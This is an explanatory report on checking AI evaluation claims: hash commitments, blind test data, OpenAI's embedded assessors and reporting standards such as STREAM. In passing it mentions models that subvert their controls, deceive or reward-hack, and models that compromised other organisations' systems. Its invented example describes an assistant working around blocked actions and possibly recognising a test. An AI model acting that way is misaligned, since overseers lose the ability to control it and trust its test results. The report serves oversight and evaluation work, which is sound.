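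Astra's results have the same complication. Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45.2 points with the standard harness but only 0.6 with the Provider Adapter, so there is no single figure for the effect of effort. When two causes interact like this, the parties should publish the score for every combination, as ARC Prize did.

### Why agreement can also mislead

Two matching scores may both be wrong for the same reason. Everyone who ran the first version of FrontierMath used the same problems, and Epoch AI later addressed errors in 42% of them. Shared software can also cause matching errors. Berriche and colleagues found that the released code for RedSage-Bench, a security benchmark, stopped a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 begins with its reasoning, so the code cut it off before it gave an answer. Fixing this and allowing enough room for the reasoning raised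 its score by 85.9 points. Two evaluators who both ran the original code would have reported similar scores, but neither score would have measured the model's knowledge of security.

Different mistakes can also cancel out. An outside group might write easier scenarios than the developer's, which raise the model's score by six points, and run them in a harness that lowers it by six. The scores would match, and nobody would have a reason to look for either problem. The parties should therefore compare their settings and regrade some outputs even when the scores agree.

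Agreement on one test doesn't show that a developer's other results are reliable. Epoch found no significant gap on GPQA Diamond for Llama 4 Maverick, although Meta had entered a specially tuned version of that model in LMArena's public ranking.

Small tests can also easily show "no significant difference" when a real gap exists. If the true gap between the two suites in the invented example were ten points, tests of 200 and 60 scenarios would detect it less than half the time. Parties that want to claim agreement should decide in advance how large a difference would matter and show that the whole interval for the gap lies within that limit. For pass rates near 90% and a limit of three points, each party would need about 770 items of its own, even if the two scores turned out identical.

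## How can a result be checked when the test is secret?

It is easiest to check a result when anyone can read the test, but evaluators often have good reasons to keep their items private. Each reason justifies withholding different material, and for a different length of time:

| Reason for secrecy | What it justifies withholding | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination: a developer could train its model on the items | Items, answers and close variants | Until the evaluator retires the test |
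| Danger: the material could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer | Items, the model's answers and successful attack prompts | Possibly for good |
| Commercial confidentiality: the material would reveal a company's methods, plans or customers | Internal code, training methods and customer records | Until a product's release, or longer for code and personal data |

None of these reasons justifies hiding who wrote and ran the test, when each part became final, how many items it has, how many the evaluator excluded, or how often the developer has received results. For example, disclosing that a suite has 220 scenarios doesn't give a model any of the answers.

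Detailed results need more care. If the outside group in the invented example reported that the assistant usually works around blocked actions, it would also tell attackers where the assistant is weakest. That could justify a short delay in publishing the detail while the developer fixes the fault, but the total should still include the failures.

Evaluators can usually publish a few sample items. They should choose these at random, because a hand-picked sample will probably contain the best ones. They should then stop scoring models on the published items.

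### The Canadian advice on selective disclosure

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends "selective disclosure", which means publishing as much as possible and deliberately choosing what to hold back. (ISED is the Canadian government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute.) The paper's list of three things that evaluators may need to withhold covers datasets with safety-critical information, adversarial techniques that would help attackers, and test sets that developers might train on, but does not include commercially confidential information.

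Evaluators should also tailor what they disclose to the audience. The public should get enough to understand the result without learning how to misuse the model. Governments and other trusted bodies can see more under suitable controls, and the developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. For example, an evaluator that finds a reliable jailbreak could send the prompts to the developer and a government institute but publish only a general description of the test.

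For dangerous datasets, ISED suggests publishing how the evaluator created and validated the data, along with metadata and possibly synthetic examples. For a test of weapons knowledge, the evaluator could publish a sample question about a harmless chemical in the same format as the real ones. This would show readers what kind of reasoning the test requires, but they would have to trust that the real questions are similar.

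ISED proposes keeping part of a benchmark private to limit contamination. The private part has to be large, because a developer can use published items to generate similar ones for training. How large it has to be is still an open question.

Some people oppose keeping tests secret. Taylor (2026), who founded the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company, calls in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* for verification against safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". There is a good case for this, because secrecy also hides a test's mistakes. Epoch AI kept most FrontierMath problems private, and about 18 months after announcing the test, it gave notice that many of them might be faulty. But models memorised some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which were public. A reasonable compromise is to publish the harness, the grader and any retired items,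 and keep only the current items secret.

### Proving that a secret test didn't change

An evaluator can prove that its test files stayed the same, without showing them to the public, by publishing a hash. This is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the fingerprint has 64 characters however large the file is. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the fingerprint to the file, or to make a second file with the same fingerprint. Even finding any two files that share a fingerprint would take around 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) attempts by trial and error.

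The procedure, called a hash commitment, has five steps:

1. On the freeze date, the evaluator collects the items, reference answers, grading prompt, exclusion rule and harness code.
2. It adds a long random number, which it keeps secret. Without this number, an outsider could guess the contents of a simple file and check the guess. A file with ten yes-or-no answers has only 1,024 possible versions, so anyone could compute all the fingerprints and see which one matches.
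3. It computes the fingerprint and publishes it somewhere that it can't backdate, such as a public registry.
4. After the test, it gives the files and the random number to a trusted party, such as a government institute or an auditor.
5. The trusted party recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the published one. It should also compare the files with the saved records of the run, because an evaluator could freeze one test and then run another.

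A matching fingerprint proves that the files existed when the fingerprint was published and haven't changed since. It doesn't prove that the items are fair, that the grader works or that the developer never saw the test, and it doesn't show how often the test was run. The developer in the invented example could have published a fingerprint, run the suite on 12 checkpoints and reported only the best score, and the fingerprint would still match.

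A dishonest evaluator could also write 20 suites, publish a fingerprint for each and later mention only the suite that gave the result it wanted. A numbered public register would make this harder if evaluators had to account for every entry.

Hashing each item separately gives readers more information. Suppose the invented developer had published a numbered list of fingerprints on 10 March, one for each scenario. The list would have had 220 entries, so readers would have noticed that the 94% result covered only 200. An outsider could also pick entries at random and ask to see those scenarios. The developer couldn't substitute better ones, because the fingerprints wouldn't match. Each scenario would need its own secret random number, so that revealing one scenario didn't help anyone guess the others.

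Checking a random sample of test items leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a reviewer reads 20 of 200 items and finds no faults, up to 26 of the 200 (13%) could still be faulty, at 95% confidence.

### Testing on data the developer never sees

Unlike a hash, a third party that keeps the data and runs the test itself can stop a developer from seeing the items. In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data in a "sequestered testbed environment" (NIST, 2026). The announcement lists three initial image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The agency plans to add language processing and other subjects, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

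According to ExecutiveGov, the programme has two kinds of participants. Data providers contribute a task and an original dataset, which other participants can't see. In return, they learn in detail how leading models perform on their problem. Model providers submit models and see how these compare with others on the same metrics. A hospital laboratory, for instance, could find out which model reads its genetic images best without giving the images to any AI company.

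If the model runs in the tester's own environment, this arrangement also keeps the prompts off the developer's servers, which the outside group in the invented example couldn't do. The developer then has to trust the tester with its model, and it may be reluctant to do that with its most valuable one.

Blind data protects against training on the test, but not against submitting many versions and keeping the best, so reports should give the number of submissions beside each score. AITE's first tasks measure image analysis ability, so they don't show whether an assistant stays within its authorised scope.

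### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sometimes the developer has more to keep confidential than the evaluator does. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only the final checkpoint miss some of the most serious risks. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Apollo says that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because its causes arose much earlier in development. Evaluators need access to training records and unreleased models to examine such risks, but companies rarely want to make these public.

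In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations. The assessors are to receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

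Two of the agreements have these terms:

| Terms | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Question | Do models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls? | How well do OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
| What the assessors may see | Relevant code and data, training records with the model's reasoning and rewards, and intermediate checkpoints | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many past transcripts and safety documents |
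| What OpenAI may withhold | Information that is technically infeasible to provide, risky for security or protected as intellectual property | Anything beyond the agreed access, since OpenAI decides on further requests |
| What the assessors may publish | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | One report, on released models only |
| What OpenAI may have redacted | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

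Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information or request redactions merely because the material is unfavourable. Apollo can also publicly describe the limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

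Apollo faces tighter rules about what it learns from conversations, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would probably discourage an employee who wants to report a problem quietly.

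In its assessment pilot with OpenAI, Transluce takes no payment from the company, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the final report will list what the team requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. The team will see at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access or redactions. The assessors can therefore raise these disputes without relying on the managers whose work they are examining, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

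METR plans to assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It is to sample checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour, and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring, and to choose its own priorities. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a separate test of the monitoring system. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In October, METR had written that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

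Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will instead analyse models during training to help with monitoring and debugging. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). It may well make the models safer, but it isn't an independent check in the same way as the other three firms' work.

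Critics say OpenAI hasn't kept its September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing the company, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like", so the critics are right about the promise.

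### Does access count as evidence?

A list of everything an assessor was allowed to open doesn't show what the assessor examined or found. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure such access produces useful results.

In the investigation after the Hugging Face attack, outside researchers had unusual access but too little time to turn all of the material into reliable evidence. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

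An assessor's report needs a denominator, just as a test score does. It needs to state how many transcripts the assessor read and how they were chosen, as well as how many were available. Suppose an assessor can open 100,000 transcripts, reads 300 chosen at random and finds no attempt at subversion. By the rule of three, up to about 1% of the transcripts, or 1,000, could still contain one. If the developer chose the 300, the assessor can't calculate any such limit.

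OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's report just because it is unfavourable, but the evidence for an unfavourable finding will often be confidential. If that evidence is redacted, readers might see a serious conclusion without the facts behind it, and OpenAI could dispute the conclusion more easily.

A reason to accept these limits is that the alternative is usually no outside evidence. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, points out that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had compromised other organisations' systems, nobody outside those companies could have discovered or verified what happened. Limited publication has also worked before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and other non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved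 which non-public information METR could disclose before it wrote the public report.

Some delay in publication can also be reasonable, because it protects users when a finding would help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. But the developer may have changed the model by the time the report appears, so the report should state which version the assessors tested and whether anyone has tested the fix.

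Limited publication is worth accepting when assessors can say what they asked for, what the company refused, and whether the redactions weakened their conclusions. If a contract also lets the company hide its refusals, readers can't tell an assessor who found no problem from one who wasn't allowed to look.

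## What do the reporting standards require, and do published reports comply?

None of the main reporting standards requires every fact a reader needs to compare an internal score with an independent one. The most specific is STREAM, a list of 28 criteria for system cards. Its first version, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), covers only tests of whether a model knows enough chemistry or biology to help someone make a weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues refined it with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

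The table compares STREAM with the July 2026 best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science; OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluations; and *Evaluation Cards*, which collects published results in a common format and flags missing information. In STREAM's column, "minimum" marks what a report must state to get any credit, and "full credit" marks what it must add. The other three make recommendations but don't grade reports.

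| Point | STREAM | International network | OpenAI's playbook | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Minimum: who wrote the answer key or grading rules, and the developer's part in any joint work | Recommends recording the model's host; omits authors and funders | Omits | Asks whether the developer or an outside party evaluated the model |
| Freeze points | Minimum: the model version tested, and whether it is the released one. Full credit: whether anyone registered in advance how to interpret the results | Recommends pre-registration and version numbers | Recommends choosing harnesses in advance when comparing models; otherwise omits | Has a field for a link to a pre-registration |
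| Run counts | Full credit: the number of runs behind the score | Recommends documenting trials and labelling test runs by purpose | Recommends reporting attempts and retries | Includes run logs in its framework, but no run count among the settings needed to repeat a test |
| Denominators | Minimum: the number of items. Full credit: how the evaluator chose them from a longer test | Recommends stating how trials are combined; omits exclusions | Recommends reporting refusals and disqualified successes | Asks which part of a benchmark and which scoring rule a score refers to |
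| Coverage | Full credit: major limits on what the test shows about the threat | Recommends naming what the test leaves out | Recommends explaining how closely the test matches the claim | Asks for goals, intended uses and known limitations |

STREAM, the network and OpenAI all leave out two important facts: who paid for the test, and how often its results reached people who could change the model. (AEF-1, the standard that SecureBio helped to write, does address conflicts of interest.)

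STREAM's wording on runs would also give the invented developer full credit without requiring it to disclose its other runs. Full credit requires the number of runs behind the published statistics. The developer ran its suite on 12 checkpoints, but the 94% comes from one run of one checkpoint, so it could answer "one". A better question would be how many times anyone had run the test on any version of the model. Likewise, a report must state whether its authors registered their interpretation in advance, so "we did not" is an acceptable answer.

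Most of these documents also weren't written for tests of conduct like the two invented suites. The network's guide leaves out agents and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. Many of the practices still apply. For example, the number of scenarios matters as much in a test of whether an assistant stays within its scope as in a test of its knowledge of viruses.

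### NIST's draft, the EU Code and EvalCards

NIST AI 800-2 is a draft guide to automated benchmarks, mainly for the technical staff who run them. NIST released it in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The network's July guide still refers readers to that draft, so the recommendations may change. The draft has three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov, it recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalising claims too far.

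Princeton University researchers note in *NIST benchmark reliability*, their comment on the NIST draft, that the draft focuses on ability but many of its practices also apply to other behaviour. NIST covers the difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in a separate publication, AI 800-3. According to ISED, Canada's advice on selective disclosure is meant to be consistent with both the NIST draft and the network's guide.

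According to the network's summary, an appendix to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result isn't caused by faults in the test), external validity (the result holds outside test conditions) and reproducibility. These don't correspond neatly to the five points in the table, but a developer would need many of the same facts to demonstrate them. For example, reproducing the invented 94% would require knowing which 200 scenarios it covers.

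EvalCards is an earlier reporting format whose name is easily confused with Evaluation Cards. *Evaluation Cards* classes EvalCards as a partial reporting framework that lacks the database of results the newer project uses. Ruchira Dhar worked on both.

### STREAM's minimum and full credit

Each STREAM criterion is worth one point for full credit, half a point for the minimum and nothing otherwise. The rule on item counts shows how this works. For the minimum, a report must give the number of unique items in the published run. If those items came from a longer test, full credit also requires the length of the original test and how the evaluator chose the items. Applied to the invented developer's suite, the rule would work like this:

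| What the developer writes | Credit |
|---|---|
| "The assistant scored 94%." | 0 |
| "The assistant scored 94% on 200 scenarios." | 0.5 |
| "The assistant scored 94% on 200 of our 220 scenarios. We left out the 20 that crashed." | 1 |

The outside group can earn the full point with "60 scenarios", because it used its whole suite. But a reviewer who doesn't know about the 20 crashed scenarios would also give the developer a full point for "200 scenarios". Requiring both the number of scenarios used and the total every time, as in "60 of 60", would prevent this, because a missing total would be obvious.

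STREAM counts only what is in the system card itself, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to find the evidence in one place. If a developer uses a public benchmark whose original paper gives human experts' scores, the developer must still repeat those scores in the card. As an exception, a developer may leave out dangerous details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body vouches for them in the report.

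### Do system cards meet STREAM?

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had helped develop STREAM, used it to score the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cards came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the scores measure how closely ordinary practice already matched the standard, not whether companies violated it.

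For most tests, two of the researchers scored each criterion separately, then all three discussed any disagreements. Only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini card. The researchers sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered the replies before finalising the scores.

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, which left 23 for the overall comparison. Sixteen of the 23 were met at least partly by at least one test in the cards, and eight were met fully. Individual tests met far fewer. The o3 card met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one laboratory test, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. The best-documented test in the Claude card met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini card met 5 of 19.

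The companies left out different things. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models find problems in laboratory work. Only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. A company could therefore improve its card by including what its competitors already report. Some of the missing facts, such as the number of questions, were already in a benchmark's original paper.

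No card met the other seven criteria. None included a sample question, fully described how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, or specified which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Sample questions matter most for private tests. Anthropic's card described a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", but readers couldn't tell whether these asked for simple facts or required planning. Reed and colleagues point out that one example, with the dangerous details removed, would help readers a great deal with little risk of contamination.

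The virology test also shows how a missing detail can make internal and independent results seem to disagree. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

A reader who saw only "59%" and "44%" for o3 might think that OpenAI had exaggerated by 15 points. A reader who saw only OpenAI's results might think that o3 was no better than o1. OpenAI's card did name the easier format, but it didn't explain how that could affect the result. (SecureBio published its recommended format only after the card came out, and OpenAI had used an early version with slightly different questions.)

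Human scores need the same care. When Reed and colleagues added them to Google's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model did, so that comparison favors the model.

The sample is small, and Reed and colleagues chose cards that were already among the most detailed, so cards from less open companies would probably have scored worse. The sample is also fairly old, and the researchers have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

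### What the Evaluation Cards audit found

*Evaluation Cards* includes a much larger audit, from June 2026, of 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its software collected results from evaluation programs, public leaderboards and community contributions, then checked which fields were filled in. To see whether someone could repeat a test, it looked for the temperature and the output length limit. For agents, it also looked for details such as the harness and the limits on the test.

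| What the audit measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric with at least one of these settings missing | 48,698 of 50,461 (96.5%) |
| Combinations with no limit on output length | 95.6% |
| Combinations with no temperature | 93.9% |
| Settings filled in by developers, on 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both sides reported | 0.0% |
| Settings filled in by outside parties, on the same 180 pairs | 16.6% |
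| Pairs of model and benchmark with only one reporter | 98.2% of 49,865 |

The comparison on the 180 shared pairs is the most useful for reading paired results. Both sides reported the same models and benchmarks, so differences in which ones they chose can't explain the gap. Outside parties reported more of the settings than developers did, but still left out about five sixths of them.

However, a field may be empty even though the developer published the setting, for example if the temperature appeared in a footnote that was never added to the database. The audit is therefore better evidence of what a reader can easily find in one place than of everything companies have disclosed.

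The same caution applies to the audit's documentation figure. The median benchmark had information for about three of the 28 fields in the full format (10.7%). But the project had matched only 211 of the 635 benchmarks to the records that supply descriptions of their purpose and limitations. Most benchmarks therefore lacked such a record, and many of their fields may be empty for that reason even if their authors documented them well.

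When only one party has reported a result, that party usually seems to be someone other than the developer. Results that only the developer had reported were most common for tests of agents, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. For most single results, then, readers seem to have an independent figure but lack the developer's own.

### Why 7.2% and 51.9% can both be right

The audit counts a disagreement when parties' scores differ by more than 5%. It found disagreements in 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with several reporters, but in 94 of the 181 groups of results (51.9%) in which several organisations had reported the same metric.

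The first denominator is about 900 pairs (1.8% of 49,865), so 7.2% is about 65 pairs. Many of the 900 probably have scores that can't be compared, for example because one party reported a score for the whole benchmark and another reported only the algebra questions. If so, those pairs can't be counted as disagreements but are still in the denominator, which lowers the rate. One pair can also include several metrics, which would explain why there are 94 disagreements in about 65 pairs.

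The 51.9% is therefore the better guide to how often parties disagree when their scores can be compared. It doesn't show how often one of them made a mistake, because scores can differ by more than the 5% threshold by chance. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of 60 items, and two parties each run the test once. Their scores would differ by more than five points in over a quarter of such comparisons, even if neither party made a mistake.

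The database helps readers see whether two scores refer to the same thing. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH to the version used (MATH-500), the organisation that reported the score, the category of problems and the scoring rule.

The paper's own counts are less consistent. Its abstract gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews, while the body gives 101,955 results and 12 interviews. The two result counts differ by only about 0.1%, which hardly affects the findings. The database may have grown while the team was writing, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

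### Is the extra disclosure worth it?

Developers publish system cards on tight schedules, and reporting on 28 criteria per test could take time that staff would rather spend on testing. McCaslin and colleagues reply that they ask mainly for facts a careful evaluator already has, that many answers take a few sentences, and that outside evaluators can fill in the parts they know best. They also provide a three-page template. Their reply is convincing for item counts, run counts and dates, which software can log, but less convincing for work that a hurried team might skip, such as checking an automatic grader against human experts.

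Evaluation Cards tries to save this work by filling in most fields automatically, partly because earlier forms that people had to complete by hand were not widely adopted. Automation makes a record more likely to exist, but it can't fill in information that was never published.

Checklists also make it easy to fill in boxes without telling readers much. To prevent this, McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague questions with specific ones, such as asking about the question writers' experience instead of how the test was "developed". They also had five people score two system cards with a near-final version of the checklist, then clarified the criteria. Some points are still easy to get. For example, an evaluator that never checked its automatic grader can get full credit on that criterion by briefly explaining why.

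Evaluation Cards gives no grades or pass marks, so evaluators have less reason to fill in boxes for show, but also less pressure to fill them in at all. A grade is more useful if reviewers check a few answers against the evaluator's logs.

The most serious objection is that a well-documented test can still be a bad one. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, saying that a report can meet STREAM even if its evaluations are highly flawed, and that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. Disclosure is still useful because it helps other people find the flaws. Reed and colleagues could examine the effect of the easier virology test because OpenAI had named the format. If OpenAI had reported only "59%", they would have had much less reason to suspect that the format masked o3's improvement.

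### The complete record for the invented example

The record below collects the facts about the two invented suites. "Not recorded" marks facts nobody wrote down, so readers don't mistake a missing value for a zero.

| Fact (all invented) | Developer's suite | Outside group's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant stays within its authorised scope, as a policy of 12 requirements defines it | The same |
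| Model tested | Final checkpoint, fixed on 20 March | The same |
| Who wrote the scenarios | Developer | Outside group |
| Who paid | Developer | Developer, through a fixed fee agreed before the test |
| Who at the developer could see the scenarios before the test | The staff who trained the assistant | Nobody |
| Who chose the harness and ran the test | Developer | Outside group, through the developer's servers |
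| Who graded | Developer | Outside group |
| Who controlled publication | Developer | Outside group; the developer could ask it to remove confidential information, but not results |
| Scenarios final from | 10 March | 1 March |
| Grading prompt final from | 25 March | 1 March |
| Harness, exclusion rule and pass threshold final from | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Trials per scenario | 1 | 1 |
| Runs | 12, all finished, on 12 checkpoints; the developer published only the best score | 1, finished |
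| Uses | 12; training staff saw every score and read the failed scenarios | 1; the developer read the report after fixing the final checkpoint |
| Scenarios in the suite | 220 | 60 |
| Exclusions | 20 crashed; cause not recorded | None |
| Refusals | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Score | 188 of 200, or 94% | 48 of 60, or 80% |
| 95% interval | 89.8% to 96.5% | 68.2% to 88.2% |
| Score if crashes count as failures | 188 of 220, or 85.5% | 48 of 60, or 80% |
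| Score with the earlier grading prompt | 182 of 200, or 91% | No earlier prompt |
| Check of the grader | People reread 47 passes and found 2 wrong, and reread all 12 failures and found 1 wrong; corrected estimate 90.5% | Not recorded |
| Requirements tested | 9 of 12 (numbers 1 to 9) | 7 of 12 (numbers 1 to 6, and 10) |
| Requirements not tested | 10, 11 and 12 | 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12 |
| Limits of the test environment | No session over two hours, and no second AI agent | The same |
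| Did the assistant recognise the test? | Not checked | Not recorded |

The developer can still fill some of its gaps, for example by counting refusals in the saved outputs. But unless an old file or message shows when it adopted the exclusion rule, that date will have to stay "not recorded".
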